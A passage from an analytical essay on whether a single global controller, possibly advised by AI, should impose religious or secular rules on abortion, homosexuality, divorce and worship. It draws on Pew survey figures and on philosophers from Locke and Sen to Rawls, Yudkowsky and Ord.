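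Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* found that many of these supporters thought sharia should apply only to Muslims. Most Muslims also favoured religious law for family and property disputes, but fewer supported severe punishments such as whipping or cutting off hands. These figures are old, but Pew's 2024 survey also found that large majorities of Muslims in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia and Nigeria favoured sharia as the official law for Muslims. Support was much lower in Turkey and Israel.

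A country could also have separate laws for each religious community instead of a single permissive or prohibitive rule. A Christian in Pakistan could then divorce under different rules from her Muslim neighbour. Most non-Muslims would have less reason to object, but a Muslim who wanted to live by other rules would still need to be able to opt out. If the law allowed this, it would be close to a permissive rule. Otherwise, it would be a prohibitive rule for everyone born into the community.

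Support for religious freedom can coexist with support for sharia. Pew Research Center found in 2013 that three-quarters of Pakistani Muslims thought non-Muslims in their country were very free to practise their religion, and that 96% of that group thought this was a good thing. About 72% of Pakistani Muslims therefore held both views.

But it is easy to approve of freedom that you think others already have. Pakistan has harsh blasphemy laws, and many of its Christians and Hindus would not call themselves very free. The question was also about other people's worship, not whether a Muslim may leave Islam. So we can't tell from these answers how many Pakistanis would accept a controller who guaranteed full religious freedom.

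### From countries to people

The next table weights Pew's 2025 figures on moral disapproval by approximate 2025 national populations, because an average that counts Sweden and India equally gives little indication of how many people would object.

| Share who call it morally unacceptable | Countries weighted equally | Weighted by population | Weighted, without India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 41% | 60% | 55% |
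| Homosexuality | 35% | 52% | 47% |
| Divorce | 19% | 41% | 25% |
| Contraception | 14% | 29% | 17% |

Weighting by population raises every figure, because Pew surveyed many small, permissive European countries. India has about 41% of the people in the 25 countries, but it accounts for only part of the increase on homosexuality, because Indonesia and Nigeria are also populous and disapprove even more. Without these three countries, the weighted figure for homosexuality would be 31%. India accounts for most of the increase on divorce.

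These weights include children, although Pew interviewed only adults. Weighting by adult population would lower the figure for homosexuality by about two points, mainly because Nigeria has so many children.

China is a larger source of uncertainty. Adding it would lower the figure from 52% to 46% if 30% of Chinese people disapproved of homosexuality, or raise it to 57% if 70% did.

### How many people would object to each rule

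Let *d* be the share of people who disapprove of a behaviour, and *e* the share of those people who also want to ban it. If everyone who wants a ban objects to a permissive rule, and everyone else objects to a ban, then

objectors to a permissive rule = *d* × *e*

objectors to a prohibitive rule = 1 − *d* × *e*

Suppose 60 out of 100 people disapprove of a behaviour and half of those want to ban it. Then 30 people object to a permissive rule and 70 object to a ban, even though most people disapprove.

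For abortion, we can estimate *e* from Pew's two surveys. In the 24 countries with both figures, weighted by population, 60% of people disapprove of abortion and 44% want it to be illegal in all or most cases. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an *e* of about 0.74. A permissive rule would displease 44% of people, and a prohibitive rule would displease the other 56%, which includes about 3% who gave no opinion.

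For the other three behaviours, we can only try a range of values. The table gives the share of people who would object to a permissive rule, and everyone else would object to a prohibitive one.

| | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.75 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Homosexuality | 13% | 26% | 39% | 52% |
| Divorce | 10% | 21% | 31% | 41% |
| Contraception | 7% | 15% | 22% | 29% |

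A ban on divorce or contraception would displease most people in these countries even if everyone who disapproved of the practice wanted it banned. A ban on homosexuality would have majority support only if more than about 97% of those who disapproved of homosexuality wanted it banned.

Anyone who wants to ban homosexuality can be expected to call it wrong and to oppose same-sex marriage, so the share who want a ban in each country can't be much higher than the smaller of those two groups. In India, for example, that is 43%. Across all 25 countries, the upper limit is about 45%, and the real figure is probably well below that. Pew didn't ask about same-sex marriage in Turkey, so this limit counts every Turk who disapproves of homosexuality.

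The result for abortion is less secure because it depends on India's unusual combination of disapproval and tolerance. Without India, about half of people want abortion to be illegal and slightly fewer want it to be legal, so banning it and allowing it would displease about equal numbers.

These 25 countries also have only about 44% of the world's people. Pew's 2025 survey left out Pakistan, Bangladesh, Egypt and Ethiopia, where many people probably want strict laws. If 45% of people in the surveyed countries, 20% of Chinese people and 70% of everyone else wanted to ban homosexuality, the worldwide figure would be about half. This scenario is pessimistic because it uses the upper limit for the surveyed countries, so a worldwide majority against a ban is likely but not certain.

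Much of the discontent comes from applying a single rule to everyone. If each country in the abortion survey had the rule that more of its people preferred, the share of objectors would fall from 44% under a worldwide permissive rule to about 29%. But women in Nigeria who wanted an abortion would be no better off than under a worldwide ban, so fewer objectors doesn't necessarily mean less harm.

### How much people would mind

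A simple count treats a woman who has to continue an unwanted pregnancy as equal to a man who dislikes the thought of strangers having abortions. Suppose that each person who wants a ban loses 1 unit under a permissive rule, and each person who doesn't want one loses *w* units on average under a ban. The two rules do equally badly when

*w* = (*d* × *e*) ÷ (1 − *d* × *e*)

If *w* is higher than this, the ban does more harm. If it is lower, the permissive rule does.

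| Rule about | Want a ban | Value of *w* at which the ranking flips |
|---|---|---|
| Contraception, if *e* = 0.5 | 15% | 0.17 |
| Divorce, if *e* = 0.5 | 21% | 0.26 |
| Homosexuality, if *e* = 0.5 | 26% | 0.35 |
| Homosexuality, at the upper limit | 45% | 0.8 |
| Abortion, 24 countries | 44% | 0.8 |
| Abortion, Nigeria only | 91% | 10 |

Across the 24 countries, a ban on abortion therefore does more harm than having no ban if the average objector loses at least about four-fifths as much from a ban as the average supporter loses without one. In Nigeria, the average objector would have to lose ten times as much as the average supporter for a ban to do more harm.

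These are averages, and most people who object to a ban would not be personally restricted by it. Suppose that out of 100 people, 45 want to ban homosexuality, three are gay, and the other 52 oppose a ban on behalf of others. If each supporter gains one unit from a ban and the 52 care half as much, the 52 lose 26 units in total. The ban then does more harm than good if each gay person loses more than about six units. If the 52 don't care at all, the threshold is 15 units. In a country where 90 out of 100 people want a ban, three are gay, and the other seven oppose it as strongly as the 90 support it, the threshold is about 28.

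A loss 15 or even 28 times as large is plausible. One person may face prison or a life without a partner, while the other has to put up with something that strangers do in private. A ban on abortion can lead to women's deaths, as it did in Romania. But opinion polls don't measure losses of this kind, so people have to judge their size.

Opponents of same-sex marriage, however, tend to hold their views more strongly than supporters. In Pew's survey, again weighted by population, 49% of people in 24 countries were in favour and 47% opposed. About three-quarters of the opponents felt strongly, compared with just over half of the supporters. In Japan, for instance, 56% were somewhat in favour and only 11% strongly.

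If a strong opinion counts more than about 1.3 times as much as a moderate one, the opponents outweigh the supporters. With weights based only on adults, the threshold is about two. A controller who weighted opinions by strength could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who counted them equally.

However, the strength of a person's opinion is a poor guide to how much they would lose if the law went against them. A lesbian who wants to marry and a neighbour who wishes her well can both choose "strongly favor", and Pew would count their answers the same, though only the lesbian needs the law to change so that she can marry.

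All these calculations give some weight to people's preferences about others' conduct. If the calculations counted only restrictions on a person's own life, a permissive rule would win on all four behaviours, however many people wanted a ban. Whether leaving out preferences about others' conduct is fair to people who want a ban is a philosophical question.

### What the estimate leaves out

The four behaviours are only part of what a controller could regulate, and permissive rules look best in that part. A secular controller could allow divorce and abortion but restrict worship, religious dress or religious upbringing. Many people who object to a ban on contraception would object at least as much to those restrictions. A religious controller who banned abortion but let people of every faith worship freely might displease fewer people than that secular controller.

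Children are a difficult case even for a tolerant controller, because someone has to decide what schools teach. A permissive rule lets a devout couple live as they like, but their daughter may learn at school that same-sex marriage is normal. The parents may care more about this than about anything the law lets other adults do. If the school taught the parents' view, a gay pupil might suffer, and other parents would object. Letting each family choose a school would reduce the conflict between parents but give the child no say.

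Some religious practices also depend on other people taking part, such as a day of rest when shops are closed and nobody has to work. If the law lets each shopkeeper choose, those who close lose customers to those who open, and after a few years most may open even though most would have preferred a common day off. A permissive law protects each person's right to rest on Saturday or Sunday, but only a compulsory day of rest would keep the whole town quiet, and it would burden people who need to work that day or who rest on a different one.

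The calculation also assumes that losses can be compared and added up. Some believers would reject this, because they rank salvation or obedience to God above every worldly good. If a believer thinks a permissive law will keep her children from being saved, she will think no finite benefit to other people can make up for it. Accepting her ranking would let one believer's loss outweigh any worldly benefit to everyone else.

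Treating losses as infinite would also leave the controller unable to choose when two faiths disagreed. Suppose one believer thinks everyone must follow a certain religious law to be saved, and another thinks following it leads to damnation. Both losses are infinite, so adding them up can't show which choice is better. The controller could reach a definite answer by treating each loss as very large but finite, but both believers would say it had misunderstood what they stand to lose.

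## Philosophical arguments: living under another group's norms

If only restrictions on people's own lives count, a permissive rule is best. Many defenders of secular government go further and claim that a tolerant secular ruler is better for believers than a religious ruler is for everyone else. A Muslim can fast, a Catholic can go to Mass and an atheist can skip worship under the secular ruler, whereas only people who agree with Catholic teaching can live as they think right under a ruler who enforces it.

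The comparison is uneven because it pairs a tolerant secular ruler with an intolerant religious one. An Albanian Muslim in 1970 would have been far better off under a devout Catholic who left the mosques open. The claim also depends on two assumptions that philosophers dispute: that people can live by their own values as long as nobody stops them, and that their wishes about how others live shouldn't count.

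### Sen's paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that respect for private choice can conflict with what everyone prefers. He began with trivial freedoms. Whether you sleep on your back or your belly should be up to you, even if most of your neighbours have a view about it. He asked whether a society could guarantee people even one such choice and still follow the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the first is better.

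His example involves a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would hate to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would rather the prude had to squirm through it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

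The contradiction takes three steps:

1. If the choice is between the lewd man reading the book and nobody reading it, only his own reading is at stake. He wants to read it, so that outcome is better than nobody reading it.
2. If the choice is between nobody reading it and the prude reading it, only the prude's reading is at stake. He doesn't want to, so nobody reading it is better.
3. Both men would rather have the prude read it than the lewd man, so by the Pareto principle that is better too.

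Every outcome is now worse than one of the others, so none is best. If each man does as he likes, the lewd man reads the book, though both would have preferred the prude to read it.

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) reviews the main replies. The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested letting people trade their rights, so that the prude promises to read the book and the lewd man promises not to. Sen answered that the lewd man would have trouble checking that the prude was reading. Either man might also refuse the deal because he thinks people should mind their own business. A controller with good enough surveillance could enforce the contract, but few people would call a society liberal if the police checked that people read what they had promised to read. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people exercise their rights as they choose and society decides only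 what is left over, even if everyone dislikes the result.

Two other critics, Hillinger and Lapham, argued that liberalism does not favour free choice when one person's choice affects another's welfare. In his reply, Sen (1971) called this version of liberalism an "empty box", because it would defend a person's freedom only when nobody else objected.

Billions of people will almost never all agree on anything, so a worldwide controller would rarely face the exact paradox. But the conflict arises only because each man has wishes about what the other does. Without those wishes, the lewd man would read the book, the prude would not, and neither would object. Anyone who defends a permissive rule therefore has to explain why objections to what other people do should count for less.

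### Preferences about other people's lives

The best-known explanation comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who separated people's personal preferences, about what they themselves will do or have, from their external preferences, about what others will do or have. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, he argued that counting external preferences defeats the purpose of adding up preferences, which is attractive because everyone's count equally. A rule that Sarah's wishes count twice would be unfair. But if many people adore Sarah and want her wishes to count twice, a supposedly neutral count that includes their preference gives her much the same advantage.

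Dislike has the opposite effect. Suppose a town has one hall, which 30 people want for Friday prayers and 20 want for dancing, while another 50 would never use it. If only those who would use the hall vote, prayer wins 30 to 20. If the other 50 vote too, and 35 of them back the dancers because they dislike Muslims, the dancers win 55 to 45. Excluding external preferences can therefore protect believers as well as sexual minorities.

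If external preferences count, a large enough majority can outweigh any loss. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that real bigots never feel strongly enough for this to happen. Chang points out that a large enough majority can make up for weak feelings. If 9,997 people out of 10,000 each gain one unit from a ban on homosexuality, the other three would each have to lose more than 3,300 units for the ban to do more harm than good.

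The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring some preferences is "undercounting" and fails to give the people who hold them equal respect. Dworkin's main answer was that no political theory can be neutral about its own truth. Utilitarians who believe that everyone's wishes count equally must think a Nazi is wrong to want Jewish people's wishes to count for less, so they can't treat his wish as one more to satisfy. Chang finds this argument too strong, since a utilitarian can reject a belief and still count the disappointment of people who hold it. He excludes external preferences anyway, because he thinks equal respect requires it. The exclusion thus depends on a moral view about equality that people who share Hart's objection need not accept.

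The exclusion also should not cover every preference with a religious source. Many people have religious reasons for how they plan their own lives, and a controller who ignored all such preferences would give no weight to a Muslim's wish to fast. Chang would count moral and religious preferences when they concern a person's own life. He quotes the economist Michael Hanemann's remark that nobody estimating the demand for fish left out Catholics who ate it from duty.

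But how a person can live depends partly on how others live. Dworkin accepted that people who want to raise their children to see sex as dignified may find this much harder once pornography has a firm hold on popular culture, even if nobody displays it in public. So although a ban restricts some people's plans, a permissive law also makes other people's plans harder to carry out. He also rejected the common argument that the law should be permissive because nobody knows the best way to live. He reasoned that if nobody knows, the best way might be to live under strict laws.

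### When the objection is about a victim

Dworkin's distinction works best when everyone directly involved has consented, as when two men live together. It works badly for abortion. A woman who believes that abortion kills a person is objecting to a wrong done to that person, whom she thinks the count has left out. Similarly, it would have been absurd in 1850 to weigh an abolitionist's distress about slavery against the planters' profits, because he was objecting to what the slaves themselves lost.

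Leaving her preference out of the count therefore does not answer her, and a controller that permits abortion still takes a side. It must either decide whether a fetus is among those whose interests count or argue, as the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson did in 1971, that a woman may refuse to sustain a fetus with her body even if it is a person.

In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin replied that most opponents of abortion don't really think a fetus has an adult's rights. Many would allow abortion after rape, which is hard to justify if the fetus has a right to life. He thought they objected because they believed human life is sacred, and that the state should leave this nearly religious belief to each person. The polls are partly consistent with this, since few Americans want abortion to be illegal in all cases. But his reply doesn't apply to people who sincerely believe that abortion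 is killing, and they have the strongest case for a ban.

Other believers can also point to victims if they sincerely think, for example, that blasphemy brings God's punishment on the whole town. If a controller accepted every sincere claim of harm, it could ban almost anything. If it accepted only claims that people of other faiths could check, it would be using a standard that some believers reject.

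### Rawls and the dispute over neutrality

The American philosopher John Rawls tried to find a standard that people of different faiths could share. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he started from the idea that sincere, intelligent people will keep disagreeing about religion as long as they are free to think. He hoped they could still support the same basic laws for different reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. For example, a Catholic might support freedom of worship because faith must be voluntary, and an atheist might support it because people should run their own lives.

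He contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce. If Catholics and Protestants stop fighting only because neither can win, the peace will last until one side is strong enough to break it. In a consensus, each side would keep to the terms even after gaining power. The difference matters a great deal for a world with a single controller, which by definition no longer needs a truce.

Rawls's consensus includes only "reasonable" views, roughly those whose holders accept fair terms of cooperation with people who disagree. Critics say this definition secures agreement by excluding people who would object. The many Bangladeshis who would put the Quran above the will of the people might not count as reasonable in Rawls's sense, in which case the consensus would leave their objections unanswered.

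Rawls did not want to impose liberal norms on the whole world. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined a Muslim country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but people of other faiths worship freely and the government consults them. He thought liberal countries should accept such a society as an equal. He also opposed a world government, which he expected to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil war.

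Even people who accept Rawls's aims can find it hard to distinguish a neutral state from a secular one. Rawls conceded that some ways of life would lose members even under fair laws, and believers notice this most in schools. In the 1980s, Christian parents in Tennessee objected to school reading books that exposed their children to other beliefs. The parents considered regular exposure harmful in itself, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1987 because the school had only asked the children to read about these beliefs, not accept them. In *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965), the Second Vatican Council's declaration on religious freedom, the world's Catholic bishops said that governments violate parents' rights if they impose on everyone a single school system without any religious teaching.

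Family law can't avoid the issue either, because a state that registers marriages has to define marriage and decide how it can end. Under ordinary divorce law, couples can't make a legally binding promise never to divorce. Since 1997, Louisiana has let couples choose a "covenant marriage" that is harder to dissolve. This accommodates some couples who want such a commitment, though a spouse may later regret the choice.

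Worship is often public as well. A ruler who lets Muslims pray at home but forbids minarets, processions and religious dress might call this tolerant, but it treats religion as a private hobby, which many believers deny it is. The bishops claimed a right to worship, teach and organise in public, and argued that people's social nature requires it. Tolerant secular rule would have to allow all of this, and some secular rulers wouldn't.

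### Religious arguments for toleration

Believers have also defended toleration on religious grounds. John Locke, in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), called it the chief mark of the true Church. He was arguing against a long Christian tradition of coercion. Goldie explains in *Locke on Religious Toleration* that preachers defended coercion with Augustine's reading of the words "compel them to come in" in Luke's Gospel.

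Locke held that God had given no ruler authority over souls, and that people couldn't grant it either, since nobody can believe something because someone else orders it. He argued that rulers have only outward force, which can't produce the inward conviction that true religion requires.

In 1690 the clergyman Jonas Proast replied to Locke that force could work indirectly, by making people listen to arguments they would otherwise ignore. The unbelief that outlasted communist rule in East Germany partly supports him. Locke's better argument is that everyone is "orthodox to himself", so if rulers may impose the true religion, each will impose his own. This argument doesn't depend on whether coercion works.

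Locke excluded atheists from toleration because he thought promises and oaths could not bind people who denied God. People who still think morality requires belief in God could likewise tolerate every other religion but not an atheist ruler.

The Second Vatican Council's declaration on religious freedom based that freedom on human dignity. The bishops declared that nobody should force people to act against their beliefs or hinder them from joining or leaving a religion, and that people keep this right even if they neglect to look for the truth. But the bishops left in place the traditional teaching that societies have a duty towards the true religion. They also wanted governments to favour religious life, and they allowed governments to limit religious freedom to protect public morality. A Catholic controller who followed the declaration would keep mosques open but could still ban abortion.

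The declaration shows that a religion's view of toleration can change, since nineteenth-century popes had condemned a general right to religious freedom. John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit who helped draft it, wrote in *The Declaration on Religious Freedom* that the civilised world had accepted this principle before the Church did.

Muslims who defend toleration often cite a verse of the Quran (2:256), "There is no compulsion in religion." Traditional commentators disagreed about how far it extends. According to one story, the verse stopped some parents in Medina from forcing their children, who had been raised as Jews, to convert. Some scholars held that later verses about fighting had cancelled it. Others, including the commentator al-Tabari, who died in 923, applied it to Jews, Christians and a few other groups who accepted Muslim rule and paid a special tax.

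Most classical jurists also thought that a man who left Islam should be put to death, so they took the verse to forbid forcing people into Islam but not forcing them to stay. Many modern scholars read the verse as a general principle and argue that the early punishments were for treason. A controller that claimed to follow the Quran could therefore allow people to leave Islam or execute them for it, depending on which scholars it agreed with.

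### The case for religious rule

The best argument for religious rule starts from the claim that no upbringing is neutral. Children mostly absorb the beliefs around them, so a ruler who declines to teach religion still shapes what they believe. If one religion is true and a person's eternal fate depends on it, a ruler who knows this and leaves children's beliefs to chance is like a doctor who withholds a cure out of respect for the patient's opinions. The argument doesn't depend on forced conversions, since the ruler could teach the faith in schools, keep its holy days and discourage what it forbids without punishing anyone for unbelief. Augustine came to support harsher measures, partly because some Christians who had rejoined his church under pressure later said they were grateful.

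A secular reader can reject the premise, but the argument is valid enough to trouble anyone who accepts the premise. Secular people give similar reasons for compulsory schooling and vaccination.

Locke's point about orthodoxy is still a serious difficulty, even for a believer who cares only about salvation. Suppose one religion is true, a quarter of the world belongs to it and only its members are saved. Under a tolerant ruler who converts nobody, 25% of people are saved. If a ruler chosen at random from the world's population instead converts everyone to his own religion, there is a one-in-four chance that everyone is saved and a three-in-four chance that nobody is, so the average is still 25%. If rulers can destroy a faith but can't create a sincere one, the average falls to about 6%, because even a ruler of the true religion would save only the people who already believed.

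The result changes if believers have good reason to expect their own side to hold power. The argument for toleration is therefore weakest for the person this question is about, a controller who already has power and is certain of being right.

### Separate communities

If no single set of rules suits everyone, people could live in separate communities under a common guarantor. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick proposed a framework in which anyone can found a community and each can be as strict as its members like. One community might ban alcohol and divorce, and another might ban churches. The guarantor stops communities from attacking each other and makes sure people can leave.

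This would satisfy many people who want a shared way of life and not just permission to live by their norms in private, such as the shopkeepers who want a common day of rest. It would not satisfy anyone who objects to what people do elsewhere. Someone who thinks abortion is killing won't accept it just because it happens 50 miles away.

The right to leave can also be of little use. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that a Hutterite colony did not have to give a share of its property to men it had expelled for joining another church, although they had worked there for years. Hutterites own their goods in common, so someone who leaves may have no money, no home and no relatives outside. The guarantor could require communities to pay people who leave, but a small colony might not survive many payments.

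Children don't choose their community. Nozick admitted that they need to learn about other ways of life, and that some communities will think it vital that they don't. If a guarantor requires this teaching, parents in every strict community will have the same complaint as the Tennessee parents, but without the requirement, children may never hear that they can leave.

Communities also contain minorities of their own. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in the 1990s that giving groups the power to run their own affairs often strengthens older men's control over women, especially in marriage, divorce and inheritance. In 1978, the US Supreme Court let the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe, refuse membership to the children of women who married outsiders, although the tribe admitted the children of men who did. Intervening would have protected those women but overridden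 the tribe's control of its own membership.

Chandran Kukathas, another political theorist, would let communities treat their members almost as they like, provided they don't force anyone to stay. Okin objects that a girl with little schooling and an arranged marriage can rarely leave. A guarantor who took her objection seriously would have to inspect schools and marriages, and strict communities would then live partly under the guarantor's norms.

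### Tolerance or belief

The framework does not require the guarantor to be secular. The Ottoman Empire was a Muslim state that let Christian and Jewish communities run their own courts for family matters. It did not treat them as equals, and until the nineteenth century a Muslim who left Islam could face execution. In Denmark today, the monarch must belong to the Lutheran church, which the state supports, but people are free to practise any religion or none, and atheists are much freer than believers were in the officially atheist Soviet Union. Same-sex couples have been able to marry in the Danish Lutheran church since 2012.

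Most of the supposed advantage of secular rule comes from tolerance. Whether people can worship, change their religion or live with a same-sex partner depends on what the ruler permits, and both religious and secular rulers can be tolerant or restrictive. Romania's government, for example, banned abortion without any religious reason.

Even when both rulers are tolerant, an official religion gives its own members a higher public standing than everyone else, whereas a secular state can treat all faiths alike. Believers can fairly reply that a school without prayer favours people who don't pray. An atheist under the Danish arrangement can ignore the official church, but a devout parent in a secular state may have to send her children to a school that she thinks endangers their souls. Under tolerant rulers, then, the believer may well have to put up with more than the atheist, which reverses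 the original claim.

A religious ruler is also more likely to start with fixed rules about sex and the family, because many scriptures contain them. This tendency has many exceptions and matters less than why a ruler is tolerant. An atheist who tolerates churches because he expects them to die out may close them if they grow. A Catholic who thinks God wants worship only if it is free has a reason to leave other faiths alone even when they are winning converts. People who had to live permanently under one of these two rulers would be safer with the Catholic if they cared most about worship, but not if they might need an abortion.

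## Futures set by one actor: the arguments and AI's own leanings

A controller with advanced AI might not have to rely on its own moral opinions. It could ask the AI which future would be best, what people would want if they thought harder, or which bargain would suit everyone. Writers on AI and the long-term future have examined each of these ideas, mostly without considering their implications for religion.

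### A narrow target

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, argues that humanity could survive and still miss most of what it might have achieved. One of his reasons is that the value of a future may depend on many factors multiplied together, so that doing very badly on one makes the total low. If there are ten factors, a future that scores 90% on nine of them and 1% on the tenth reaches about 0.4% of the best possible value.

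MacAskill's model makes the choice between a secular and a religious controller look all-or-nothing, though he doesn't compare the two himself. If worship is one of the factors in a world's value, a kind and prosperous world without it is almost worthless, and the same is true of a devout world that forbids sexual freedom if that freedom is a factor.

A critic points out in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* that multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 can never give a negative result, although a future could easily be worse than nothing. People who might face prison or flogging under a controller have more reason to worry about such a future than about missing the best possible one. More reassuringly, MacAskill's co-author Fin Moorhouse says in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren,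 since our own world with all the suffering removed might have only that much value.

### Would reflection bring people together?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people in power would find the narrow target and aim for it. A surprising number of their early readers thought even a dictator would, because with good advice and plenty of time he would work out what is truly valuable and come to want it.

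MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this. People today agree about health and wealth largely because these help with almost any plan. A monk and a hedonist both want a cure for malaria, but they may want very different things once nobody is ill or poor. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

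They don't think the spread of liberal values shows that everyone is heading for the truth, either. If China had industrialised first, or Germany had won the Second World War, people might now call some other trend progress. They accept that the world's values seem to be broadly converging, which is more than the surveys support. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries have moved apart on homosexuality, divorce and abortion.

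Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that most people wouldn't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to arrive at the same ones.

Many people would also limit how far they reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some to accept only conclusions that leave their starting beliefs intact, such as religious or environmentalist ones. Politicians already behave like this when they hire advisers who share their outlook.

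A religious controller might therefore ask an AI how to apply scripture but never whether scripture is true. A secular controller could be just as closed-minded, asking how to spread gender equality but not whether a believer's objections to it have merit. Even a controller who asked every question might not get an answer about religion, because much depends on whether God exists and what happens after death, and an AI may be no better able than a human to observe either.

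But this argument is about agreeing on the best possible future. Even if reflection doesn't lead people to a shared ideal, it might lead them to the more modest agreement on basic laws that Rawls hoped for.

### What people would want if they knew more

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without getting him what he wants. The AI would correct everyone's wishes in this way, on every subject, and act only where the corrected wishes agreed.

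Agreement here is not a majority vote. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people could offset a weak and confused one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and if people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would shut down. (Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of this within two days and demoted the rules on agreement to optional extras.)

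That caution doesn't settle a dispute such as abortion, because each side can describe its aim as prevention, whether of killings or of forced pregnancies.

Yudkowsky discusses faith mainly through a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers building such an AI and humble enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew with the same task. He would ignore an instruction to obey the Quran, but they could tell him to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, confident that better-informed people would come to Islam. Since he would give them the same advice, they should follow it too.

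This agreement depends on opposite predictions. Suppose a Muslim and an atheist each think there is an 80% chance that informed humanity would come to share their view. Both would prefer Yudkowsky's procedure to an even chance of the other side taking control, though at least one of them must be badly wrong. But a controller who already has power can impose its own view for certain, so the procedure would appeal to it only if it doubted itself.

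Yudkowsky saw that the programmers might not accept the result. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could call everything off. He wouldn't want the terrorists to look, in case they found that everyone ends up an atheist and were tempted to interfere. A secular controller who found that everyone ends up devout would face the same temptation.

It is unclear what the procedure would do to faith. Yudkowsky says that if some holy book really is the source of all goodness, the AI would discover this. In another of his examples, Fred hopes to become a celestial being who hates nobody. The extrapolated Fred learns that celestial beings are a myth but still wants to be free of hatred. A Christian's compassion might outlast her belief in God in the same way. She could object that this would lose what matters most to her, because she worships God for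 his own sake, not to become kinder.

The result may also depend on the order of the extrapolation steps. Learning more might weaken a believer's faith, but becoming more like the person they wish to be might strengthen it, since many believers wish they doubted less. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try a second order if the first produced no agreement, and the choice of order could determine whether humanity's extrapolated wishes were religious.

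This scheme would not guarantee minorities protection. Yudkowsky admits that an extrapolated majority of 80% might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to write in a list of rights, because programmers who did so would be imposing their own values on everyone, and he expects he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. Both a devout minority and a gay minority would have to hope that the wiser version of humanity was tolerant.

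### Moral trade

People who can't agree may still be able to make a deal. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible only because the parties have different moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, in exchange Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor, and each thinks the world is better for it.

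Even direct opponents can trade. If one person is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against it, the donations roughly cancel out. Both would do better to give the money to a charity they both like. Ord says groups for and against abortion could make the same arrangement. If their campaigns really do cancel out, someone who thinks abortion is killing would not make the victims worse off by agreeing, though she might feel that she was abandoning them.

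Ord's theory has an awkward consequence for a world with a single controller. People trade only if the deal is better for them than what would happen without it. Suppose a secular group and a religious group disagree about marriage law and whether everyone must keep a holy day. The numbers show how much each group values getting its way.

| | Marriage law | Holy day |
|---|---|---|
| Secular group | 9 | 1 |
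| Religious group | 4 | 6 |

If each group has an even chance of taking control and deciding both matters, each can expect 5 points. If they agree in advance that the secular group will decide marriage law and the religious group the holy day, they get 9 and 6. But a group already in control has all 10 of its points, so the deal would lose the secular group one point or the religious group four. Both groups therefore benefit from the deal only if they agree to it before either takes control.

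A controller might still bargain for something it can't take by force. A religious ruler who wants sincere worship needs people's cooperation, and so does a secular ruler who wants their free consent. A ruler who cares only about obedience has no such reason to bargain.

People may refuse to trade some of their values. Ord accepts that people won't agree to do what they think is forbidden, and notes in a footnote that trading sacred things for ordinary ones can make people uneasy. A believer may also say that God's law isn't hers to trade. People outside a deal can object to it too, as Catholics elsewhere might if two groups agreed to allow abortion in one region.

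MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade is the most likely way to reach a very good future, partly because superintelligent AI could make contracts that nobody can break. They also warn that bargaining invites threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who does. Religious people might be especially vulnerable to such threats, because scriptures and shrines are very easy to desecrate.

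### Whether religious goods are cheap

Trade is easiest when one side's wishes take few resources to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one group turning our galaxy into a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia while another takes all the other galaxies we can reach, so both get nearly everything they want. Trade works badly when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. If Annie and Bob both think worship is what matters but worship different gods, no single act of worship satisfies them both. Each might gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment.

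Believers want many things, and only some would become cheap in a very rich future. The classification below applies these ideas, but MacAskill and Moorhouse do not make it themselves.

| What believers may want | Would wealth make it easy to grant? | Who else has to give way? |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, rites and free time for worship | Yes | Almost nobody |
| A community with its own schools and calendar | Yes | Its children and dissenters |
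| One particular holy site | No | Others who revere the same site |
| As many worshippers as possible | No, because there is no upper limit | Anyone with another use for the resources |
| A world in which everyone obeys God's law | No | Everyone who disagrees |

Jews and Muslims revere the same hilltop in Jerusalem, and no amount of money can create a second one. They can sometimes share a holy site. At the Tomb of the Patriarchs in Hebron, each group has its own section and gets the whole building for ten days a year, though only under heavy guard.

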